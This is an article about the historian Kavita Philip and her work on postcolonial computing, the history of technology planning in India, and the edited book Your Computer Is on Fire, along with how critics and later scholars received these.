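When knowledge seems to spread from advanced places to backward ones, the authors look for movement the other way. Their example is the Mukurtu Wumpurrarni-kari Archive, which some of the Warumungu people of central Australia built with the anthropologist Kimberly Christen and software developers. Access depends on kinship, because among the Warumungu some relatives may look at and speak about certain things and others should turn away. An item in the archive is therefore neither public nor private. This does not fit most arguments about digital property, in which open-access campaigners and defenders of copyright both assume that an item must be one or the other.

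Christen and others later turned the archive's software into Mukurtu, a free platform that Indigenous communities in several countries use, so in this case a technical idea did spread beyond the place where it began. The authors had warned against treating such practices as nobler than others or as a source of solutions for everyone else.

The final tactic is to begin with particular circumstances instead of adding them to a simple model later as complications. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, people labelled images or rewrote sentences for pennies, and software developers could use their answers almost as if a program had produced them. Amazon classed the workers as contractors, so they had no right to a minimum wage, and most made a few dollars an hour. A survey that Irani had worked on found that 15 per cent always or sometimes relied on the site to make ends meet,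 and that a larger share of these workers were in the United States, although the technology press had reasoned that people did the work for fun or lived in poorer countries. Philip, Irani and Dourish count the workers as part of the machinery of computing from the start, along with chip factories and their waste, whereas a model that starts with chips and code would bring them in late, as a social issue.

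### The request for a road map

Philip and colleagues say they took these stories from larger research projects and used them as anecdotes to show how each tactic raises questions. They chose each case because it fitted, so the cases can illustrate their argument but can't test it. The article tells Erin's story only from her point of view. Nobody from the Indian team describes what it was like to receive her instructions, which is a surprising gap in an article about whose work goes unnoticed.

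Philip, Irani and Dourish admit that designers "would be justified in asking for a road map", and wonder whether they themselves are just throwing a wooden shoe into the machine. They have no design method to offer and don't want one, and they call postcolonial computing "more mode than method; more tactic than strategy". They distrust the claim that a fixed procedure would work anywhere, and such a procedure could become a routine that stopped people from noticing anything new.

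This is consistent, but it won't help someone who has to deliver a prototype in a few days. The approach is more useful earlier, when an organisation is deciding which problem to work on. If HealthWorks had asked why it preferred bacteria to fluoride, it might have changed its plans, and it wouldn't have needed a theory of design to do so. But the people who read HCI papers often don't choose which problem to work on.

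### Historians, critics and later uses

Historians of computing could use the approach without a step-by-step method. In *Postcolonial Histories of Computing* (2016), Prieto-Ñañez applied it to a 1984 attempt to build a "national" personal computer in Colombia. A network of electronic parts businesses produced the prototype, which failed because engineers trained in the United States were sceptical of it. The engineers may have been right about the machine, but Prieto-Ñañez also found that people represented local manufacture as traditional and rudimentary, which a history concerned only with when computers reached Colombia would have missed. In Australia, according to Stronger Smarter (2019), Chris Lawrence of the University of Technology, Sydney, used the conference paper as a foundation for his work on "digital land rights".

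The main challenge to postcolonial computing came from Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University in Britain. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, Ali (2016) argued that computing is thoroughly colonial because it is modern and the modern world was built on colonialism. He wanted a "decolonial" computing in which practitioners ask who is doing the computing and from where, and start from people at the edges of the world system. He objected that postcolonial computing did not address race or reparations. He also thought that postcolonial theory relied so heavily on French philosophers that it amounted to "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism".

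Ali is right that neither paper discusses reparations. He is partly right about race. The 2012 article mentions children of colour, stereotypes of Asians and the Asian women on the assembly line, but it doesn't make race a main category of analysis, which is odd given that Philip's first book had the word in its subtitle. His charge about philosophers is weaker, because he also relies on Martin Heidegger and uses the same idea that Philip and her co-authors had borrowed, of people and things kept in reserve until someone needs them. Ali also says that postcolonial theory tends to neglect economics. That may be true of the theory, but these two papers are about factory labour, trade pressure and piecework.

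The two camps soon overlapped. Irani spoke at NYU's *Decolonial Computing* workshop in 2016, where Lawrence Liang gave the closing remarks, and Philip later wrote a chapter called "The Internet Will Be Decolonized". Ali (2021), in *Decolonising computing*, still distinguished his position from the workshop speakers'. He thought they concentrated on alternatives at the margins, while he wanted to challenge mainstream computing at its centre and ask whether societies should embrace computerisation at all.

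Irani and Philip (2018) themselves raised another difficulty in *Negotiating Engines of Difference*, asking how far theories that grew out of British rule in India apply elsewhere. Spain and Portugal lost most of their American colonies much earlier than Britain lost India, and Latin America later had to deal with the United States during the Cold War. Indigenous peoples in the Americas have lived through several layers of colonial violence that these theories don't capture. The 2012 article had used cases from Brazil and Australia without discussing this problem.

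Researchers in Africa and the Arab world had further doubts. In *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI* (2021), Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues drew on their experience of two regional research communities, AfriCHI and ArabHCI. They thought postcolonial computing tended to address colonialism from an elite viewpoint, but they found it hard to draw a firm line between postcolonial and decolonial work. Many of their colleagues didn't use the word "decolonisation", and they knew of no equivalent in Arabic or the main African languages. They also reported a study of 306 CHI papers from 2013 to 2016, which found that authors writing about non-Western places had to describe the setting in detail, while knowledge from Western studies passed as normal. The study is better evidence than any of the 2012 anecdotes for the claim that HCI treats Western design as universal.

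Recent work on artificial intelligence has returned to postcolonial computing. *Alignment Debt* (2025) uses it to explain why large language models lean towards Western values, and why some users in India have to switch languages, simplify their questions or give up on a feature. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) cites the 2010 paper in arguing that speech software that works best in colonial languages can extend a colonial form of rule. In both, the theory suggests where to look and why a pattern might exist, but testing the systems is necessary to measure the gap.

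"Decolonial" is now a more common label than "postcolonial" in this kind of work. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how online platforms prioritise colonial content, uses the label. *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai'i, says that decolonial research has moved beyond "postcolonial critiques of representation". That phrase describes the Irvine papers poorly. They discuss the laptop advertisement but say far more about who assembled the laptop, who could legally copy a Macintosh, and why a charity chose not to work on the fluoride that villagers complained about.

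## Indian technology, Your Computer Is on Fire and UBC, 2013 to 2026

While still at Irvine, Philip began studying the history of technology in independent India. From 2013 to 2017 she had a project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin on economic planning, and she was a visiting scholar there in 2017.

India's Five Year Plans set out the government's intended investments and the results it hoped for. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Post-Independence Indian Planning*, a short account of the project, quotes the first plan's view that rapid growth was "conditional upon additions to and improvements in the technological framework". These improvements would come with a high rate of capital formation, meaning heavy investment in lasting assets such as dams, factories and machines. Better equipment would let each worker produce more, and the extra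 output would help pay for more equipment.

This is reasonable economics, but it assumes that technology arrives with the money and works much the same everywhere. A new well in a village where a few families own most of the land mainly helps those families. The planners acknowledged in all their documents that social conditions limited growth, but they still built their forecasts around the technology.

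Some people objected at the time. In October 1952 the *Economic Weekly* printed a letter signed "Samaja Shastrajna", which means roughly "sociologist". The writer complained that only in India could a government launch a five-year plan "without consulting a single sociologist" who knew the people's institutions at first hand. The complaint came late, since the plan had already been running for about twenty months when the government made it public that December.

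Philip uses the letter to question how later scholars write about planning. They tend to contrast a grand plan with people who won't obey it, or technical knowledge with life on the ground. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known example. But if officials and their critics both knew in 1952 that the plans fitted badly, historians add little by pointing this out. It would be more useful to explain why technology remained central to the plans anyway. The project set out to re-examine planning with newer ideas from the history of technology, but the institute's account describes only the problem and gives no findings.

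### From the farmer to the software engineer

Philip's *Telling histories of the future* (2016) begins with the change in India's model citizen from the farmer, at independence in 1947, to the software engineer sixty years later. The article appeared in a special issue of *Identities* on the look and feel of India after its market reforms. Philip examines popular images of technology, including the idea that India had used computers to "leapfrog" over its underdevelopment, and finds them contradictory. She argues that the new model citizen brought new assumptions about how information technology shapes people's behaviour as citizens and their sense of the nation.

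The image changed much more than the workforce did. When the article appeared, farming still employed more than two-fifths of Indian workers, while software and outsourcing employed a few million people in a country of 1.3 billion. This gap makes the image worth studying, because a government that takes the engineer as its model may start to see everyone else as a problem. The same year, Philip asked whether Indian planners now valued the technologically mobile and were casting farmers and other non-digital workers as the new backward people. Her first book describes officials who called the hill tribes "backward" while depending on their labour.

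*The future arrives earlier in Palo Alto* (Greenspan, Menon and colleagues, 2016) is a conversation about science fiction and whether India and China are still "catching up" with the West. Philip spoke with Anna Greenspan, a philosopher of digital culture, Jeffrey Wasserstrom, a historian of China who was her colleague at Irvine, and the novelist Anil Menon. Philip grew up in socialist India, when the economist Walt Rostow's theory that all countries pass through the same stages of growth made it seem obvious that India was at an early stage. She says Indians who came of age in the 1990s don't think they are catching up with anybody.

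One of her examples is a joke by Carolina Vallejo, a design student at New York University. A teacher had given Vallejo's class a week to design something for "the so-called Third World". Vallejo responded with a competition, Design for the First World, in which people from poor countries would solve the problems of rich ones. Philip enjoyed this but thought it only reversed the hierarchy. The students would still look for jobs in an economy built on global consumption, and few of them would learn enough history to design differently.

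India's technology policy had never followed one path. After independence, some projects tried to hold back factory production, while others pursued the biggest technology available, including large dams, atomic energy and a space programme. Philip prefers to say that technology had several meanings in the new nation at once, rather than call this schizophrenic. The Second Five Year Plan, which began in 1956, put public money into heavy industry and left many consumer goods to hand production, partly because handwork employed more people. This supports her view that the policy was not simply confused, but it suggests that the need for jobs mattered at least as much as what technology meant to people.

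Leapfrogging usually means that a company or government builds mobile-phone towers in places that roads have not yet reached. Philip also extends the idea to illegal copying, using *Spider-Man 3* as her case. In April 2007 Reuters reported that the film was already on sale in the streets of Beijing. Sony later said its investigators had found the previous film in the new film's packaging. The real film opened in China on 3 May, a day before its US release, and Philip attributes the early opening partly to pressure from pirates. Wasserstrom remembered that the only American film showing during his year in Shanghai, in 1986 and 1987, was the first *Superman*, from the late 1970s.

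The release date is decent evidence that piracy changed how studios treated Asian audiences. Philip goes further and says that California's technology boom depended on Indian engineers, many of whom had trained partly on pirated technology. She offers no figures, and her statement that "everyone privately acknowledges" this is hard to check. The claim is quite plausible, given what licensed software cost relative to an Indian student's budget. It also brings her closer to Lawrence Liang's defence of piracy, which rests on what copying does for people, than she was in her 2014 chapter on the figure of the pirate.

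She is less impressed by legal forms of improvisation. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, launched the "Make in India" campaign, and software developers were giving up their weekends to hackathons, where they built programs together quickly. Philip sees this as a clever answer to the old complaint that colonialism destroyed Indian manufacturing. But she points out that it also channels a great deal of unpaid labour into training, which states and companies once had to pay for.

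### Science fiction as a model for history

Menon sorts Indian science fiction into three kinds: nationalist, mimetic and whimsical. The nationalist kind goes back to a story by Kylas Chunder Dutt, a student in Calcutta, about the last days of a young rebel who dreams of a free India in 1945, two years before the country became independent. The mimetic kind imitated Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. In Bibhas Sen's whimsical *Zero-Sum Game*, India demands royalties from the United States for using the number zero.

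Philip applies the same scheme to the history of science. Early historians wrote about French botany or the English Industrial Revolution as national achievements, and even those sympathetic to Asia asked why modern science had developed only in Europe. Indian and Chinese scholars replied by showing that their countries had a glorious scientific past. She values the facts they uncovered but calls this work mimetic, because it copied the European form of argument and still judged past knowledge by how close it came to present-day truth.

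She would also like to see a whimsical kind of history that crosses disciplines and asks what makes a study a history of science. Her models include D. D. Kosambi, who trained in the sciences, wrote history and took part in the movement against British rule. Philip insists that she does not want to abandon standards, and Kosambi is a good example because he was a serious mathematician. Sen's whimsical story makes fun of both boasting about ancient Indian mathematics and modern intellectual property in the same joke, which a solemn rebuttal couldn't do. A historian could learn from its economy, but would still have to establish where zero came from.

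The conversation ends with a discussion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had recently met the leaders of both India and China. Philip thinks technology companies will befriend whoever is in power, because they want customers and, in India, skilled programmers at a fraction of Californian wages. She worries more about the belief that technology offers a shortcut around racism, sexism and inequality. That belief was the main target of her next book.

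### *Your Computer Is on Fire*

Philip edited *Your Computer Is on Fire* with three other historians of computing and media. Thomas Mullaney works on Chinese typewriters and computers, Benjamin Peters wrote a history of the failed Soviet internet, and Mar Hicks studies women in British computing. The editors began planning the book in 2015 and held symposia at Stanford and the Computer History Museum. The MIT Press published it on 9 March 2021.

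Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, argue against the idea that computers are neutral or naturally progressive. Hicks writes that the computer revolution "left social and political hierarchies untouched" and sometimes strengthened them. In a review for scholars of rhetoric, also titled *Your Computer Is On Fire*, Harrison explains that the book's three parts follow three properties of fire. Fire is hot, so "Nothing Is Virtual" covers the physical side of computing, such as the electricity, metals and labour behind cloud storage. Fire destroys, so "This Is an Emergency" covers harms such as discrimination against women programmers and voice assistants that work badly for some accents. Fire also spreads, so "Where Will the Fire Spread?" covers the same problems in other places and what people might do about them.

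Sreela Sarkar's chapter in the last part bears directly on Philip's discussion of the software engineer. Sarkar studied a computer-skills course for women in Seelampur, a poor district of Delhi. The image of the digital citizen had reached Seelampur, but most graduates found no job in the formal economy. Those who did usually started in low-level jobs, on short contracts that an employer could end suddenly, and some faced harassment from male customers.

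### "The Internet Will Be Decolonized"

In her chapter, Philip argues that the internet carries on colonial patterns of dominance and control, both in its equipment and in the ideas people have about it. Her central claim, as Loeb quotes it in *Burn It All*, is that "the infrastructural internet, and our cultural stories about it, are mutually constitutive". The infrastructural internet is the cables, data centres and other equipment that carry the traffic, and "mutually constitutive" means that the equipment and the stories each help to make the other what it is.

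The routes of undersea cables can shape how people understand the internet's history. Victorian companies laid telegraph lines between Britain and its colonies, and many fibre-optic cables now come ashore near the old stations, partly because the same ports remained centres of business. On a map of today's cables, some places look like natural hubs and others like remote edges. Someone unaware of the telegraph history could easily conclude that the internet began in advanced countries and is gradually reaching backward ones.

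It is harder to show that stories influence equipment than the reverse, but India provided a good case in 2016. Facebook was offering Free Basics, which gave people a small selection of websites without data charges, and described it as a way to connect the poor. Indian campaigners said that it would let Facebook decide what the poor could see, and some called it digital colonialism. That February the telecoms regulator banned companies from charging different prices for different content, and Facebook withdrew the service from India. Marc Andreessen, a member of Facebook's board, wrote on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for Indians, and then apologised.

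So an argument about colonial history helped change what a company could offer over a network, though it was not the only cause. Later in 2016 a new mobile operator, Jio, cut data prices so sharply that free access to a handful of websites lost most of its appeal. Stories and infrastructure may shape each other, but not equally. Anyone can tell a new story about the internet, whereas a long undersea cable costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and large American technology companies now pay for many of them.

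Peters's chapter, which comes just before Philip's, gives her argument some support. He compares the American ARPANET, an ancestor of the internet, with networks that governments planned in the Soviet Union and Chile, and finds that networks grow inside existing hierarchies instead of bypassing them. This makes the "Will" in Philip's title ambitious, because if networks usually reproduce the power structures around them, decolonising the internet would require changes well outside it.

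### Just-so stories

Philip also wrote the first of the book's two afterwords, "How to Stop Worrying about Clean Signals and Start Loving the Noise". Communications engineers try to remove as much noise as possible because it makes a message harder to recover. Philip recommends the opposite attitude to history, and says the book has preferred "complex, contradictory, contingent explanations over just-so stories".

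Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* are children's tales about how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. Scholars use the name for any neat explanation that starts from the present and makes it look inevitable. A just-so story about computing might say that brilliant men invented a better machine, everybody wanted one, and the rest of the world caught up. Hicks's account of Britain describes a history that is contingent in Philip's sense. British employers had plenty of experienced women programmers and pushed them out, which damaged the country's computer industry. The employers could have kept these women, and the industry might have done better.

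Language, history and politics all matter to Philip's argument, and she asks designers to accept "language overturning one's most cherished design principles". Other chapters give examples: Andrea Stanton writes about word processors that treat the needs of some scripts as a deviation, and Mullaney about people who had to type other scripts on the QWERTY keyboard. An engineer brought up on English might assume that text runs left to right and that each letter keeps its shape, but Arabic runs right to left and its letters change shape according to their neighbours. The engineer can treat Arabic as an exception and patch the program, or conclude that the original design principle only described English.

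Complex explanations are harder to disprove than simple ones, because an explanation with enough causes can fit almost any outcome. There is also some tension between the book's slogans and its historical chapters. Mullaney declares in the introduction that "the time for equivocation is over", and chapters have titles like "Typing Is Dead" and "Gender Is a Corporate Tool". A reader who took in only these slogans could come away with a just-so story in which power explains everything. The historical chapters avoid this when they show who made a decision and what else that person could have done.

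Philip spreads the blame more widely than most critics of the technology companies do. She writes that "our addiction to the excitement of invention", together with our enjoyment of sophisticated personal technology, has brought us to the brink of ruin, while also brightening our lives and giving us new ways to act together. This account is honest in acknowledging that companies didn't force phones on everyone. But "our" hides differences between people, as Philip's earlier work shows. The women who assembled the cheap laptops in her 2012 article with Irani and Dourish were also part of computing, but they presumably got less enjoyment from it.

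### How critics received the book

Most reviewers liked the book. Maceviciute (2022), in *Your computer is on fire*, found it lively and almost free of jargon, and said her family were arguing over who would read it next. Kneese (2021), in *Chasing White Supremacy into Tech's Lairs*, called it the book that "tech critics and organizers have been waiting for", and liked that it relies more on case studies than on broad declarations. She agrees that changing the stories people tell about technology can have real effects, but she doesn't expect tech companies to reform themselves. She places her hopes mainly in workers who organise, from Amazon warehouse workers to people doing piecework online.

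Nikki Usher, writing in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly* in 2022, thought that scholars already in these debates would know much of the material in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, since several chapters condense their authors' earlier books. Usher recommended it for undergraduate teaching, and the editors had designed it with students in mind. Lindsay Clark of *The Register* complained that it lacked specifics on regulating AI, breaking up monopolies and taxing companies fairly. Hicks does tell readers to support workers, vote for regulation and join protests, but this advice is not detailed enough for drafting a law. In 2012, Philip, Irani and Dourish had expected a similar complaint from designers and had declined to supply a method.

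Loeb, a historian who studies warnings about technology, wrote the longest and warmest of these reviews. He compares the 2021 book, in which critics wrote every chapter, with *The Computer Age*, which the same press published in 1979. The contributors to the earlier book, including Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, mostly expected computers to turn out well. Its editors gave one chapter to a critic, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, placed it in a separate section and printed two replies after it.

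Loeb goes back further, to Lewis Mumford, who warned in 1956 that people would make a "cybernetic god" of the thinking machine. Few of Mumford's readers had ever seen a computer, so the warning was easy to dismiss. In 1990 Chellis Glendinning could still propose dismantling computer technologies altogether. Loeb thinks that by 2021 her proposal seemed dangerous and absurd, because people depended on computers for so much. Peters similarly says in the second afterword that he can leave social networks but many others can't.

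The comparison usefully corrects the idea that nobody saw the trouble coming. It is weaker evidence that the critics had better judgement than the optimists, because Loeb picks out warnings that now look right. A fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing and the optimists' successful predictions.

### The chair at UBC

Philip moved to Vancouver around the time *Your Computer Is on Fire* came out. An undated UBC announcement says she had taken up the President's Excellence Chair in Network Cultures and a professorship in English. It credits her with 25 years of work across the disciplines, which would suggest 2021 if counted from her 1996 doctorate. The book's author's note, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, lists her at Irvine. But publishers prepare such notes months ahead, and the book's opening pages were in proof by October 2020, so the note doesn't establish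 when she left. It also lists her as an associate professor, while UBC says she had been a professor of history. Either Irvine promoted her shortly before she left, or UBC used "professor" loosely.

UBC describes Network Cultures as the study of "data-driven knowledge environments" and the cultural and political processes they produce. Its researchers look at information systems more than at individual texts. Where a traditional literary scholar might study how a novel's narrator misleads the reader, a scholar of network cultures might ask how library catalogues, online shops and recommendation software determine who comes across the novel and what they take it to be. UBC's examples include the study of media systems in fiction and of the links between computer operating systems and race.

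According to UBC, a cultural object gets its meaning from the "discourse network" that forms its infrastructure. The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler used this phrase for the technologies and institutions through which a society selects, stores and processes information. In UBC's description infrastructure shapes meaning, but in her chapter on the internet Philip describes each as shaping the other, which leaves more room for writers and campaigners to change the systems they work with.

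Philip has two physics degrees and a doctorate in STS, but she had started out in a former English department at Georgia Tech, and UBC's English department was already working on infrastructure, media theory and the environment. The university also wanted the chair to build on its research in Asian diasporic and Indigenous studies. Her associated posts in geography and STS fit her earlier work, and UBC's climate-justice profile of her still lists nineteenth-century environmental knowledge in British India first, ahead of information technology in India after independence.
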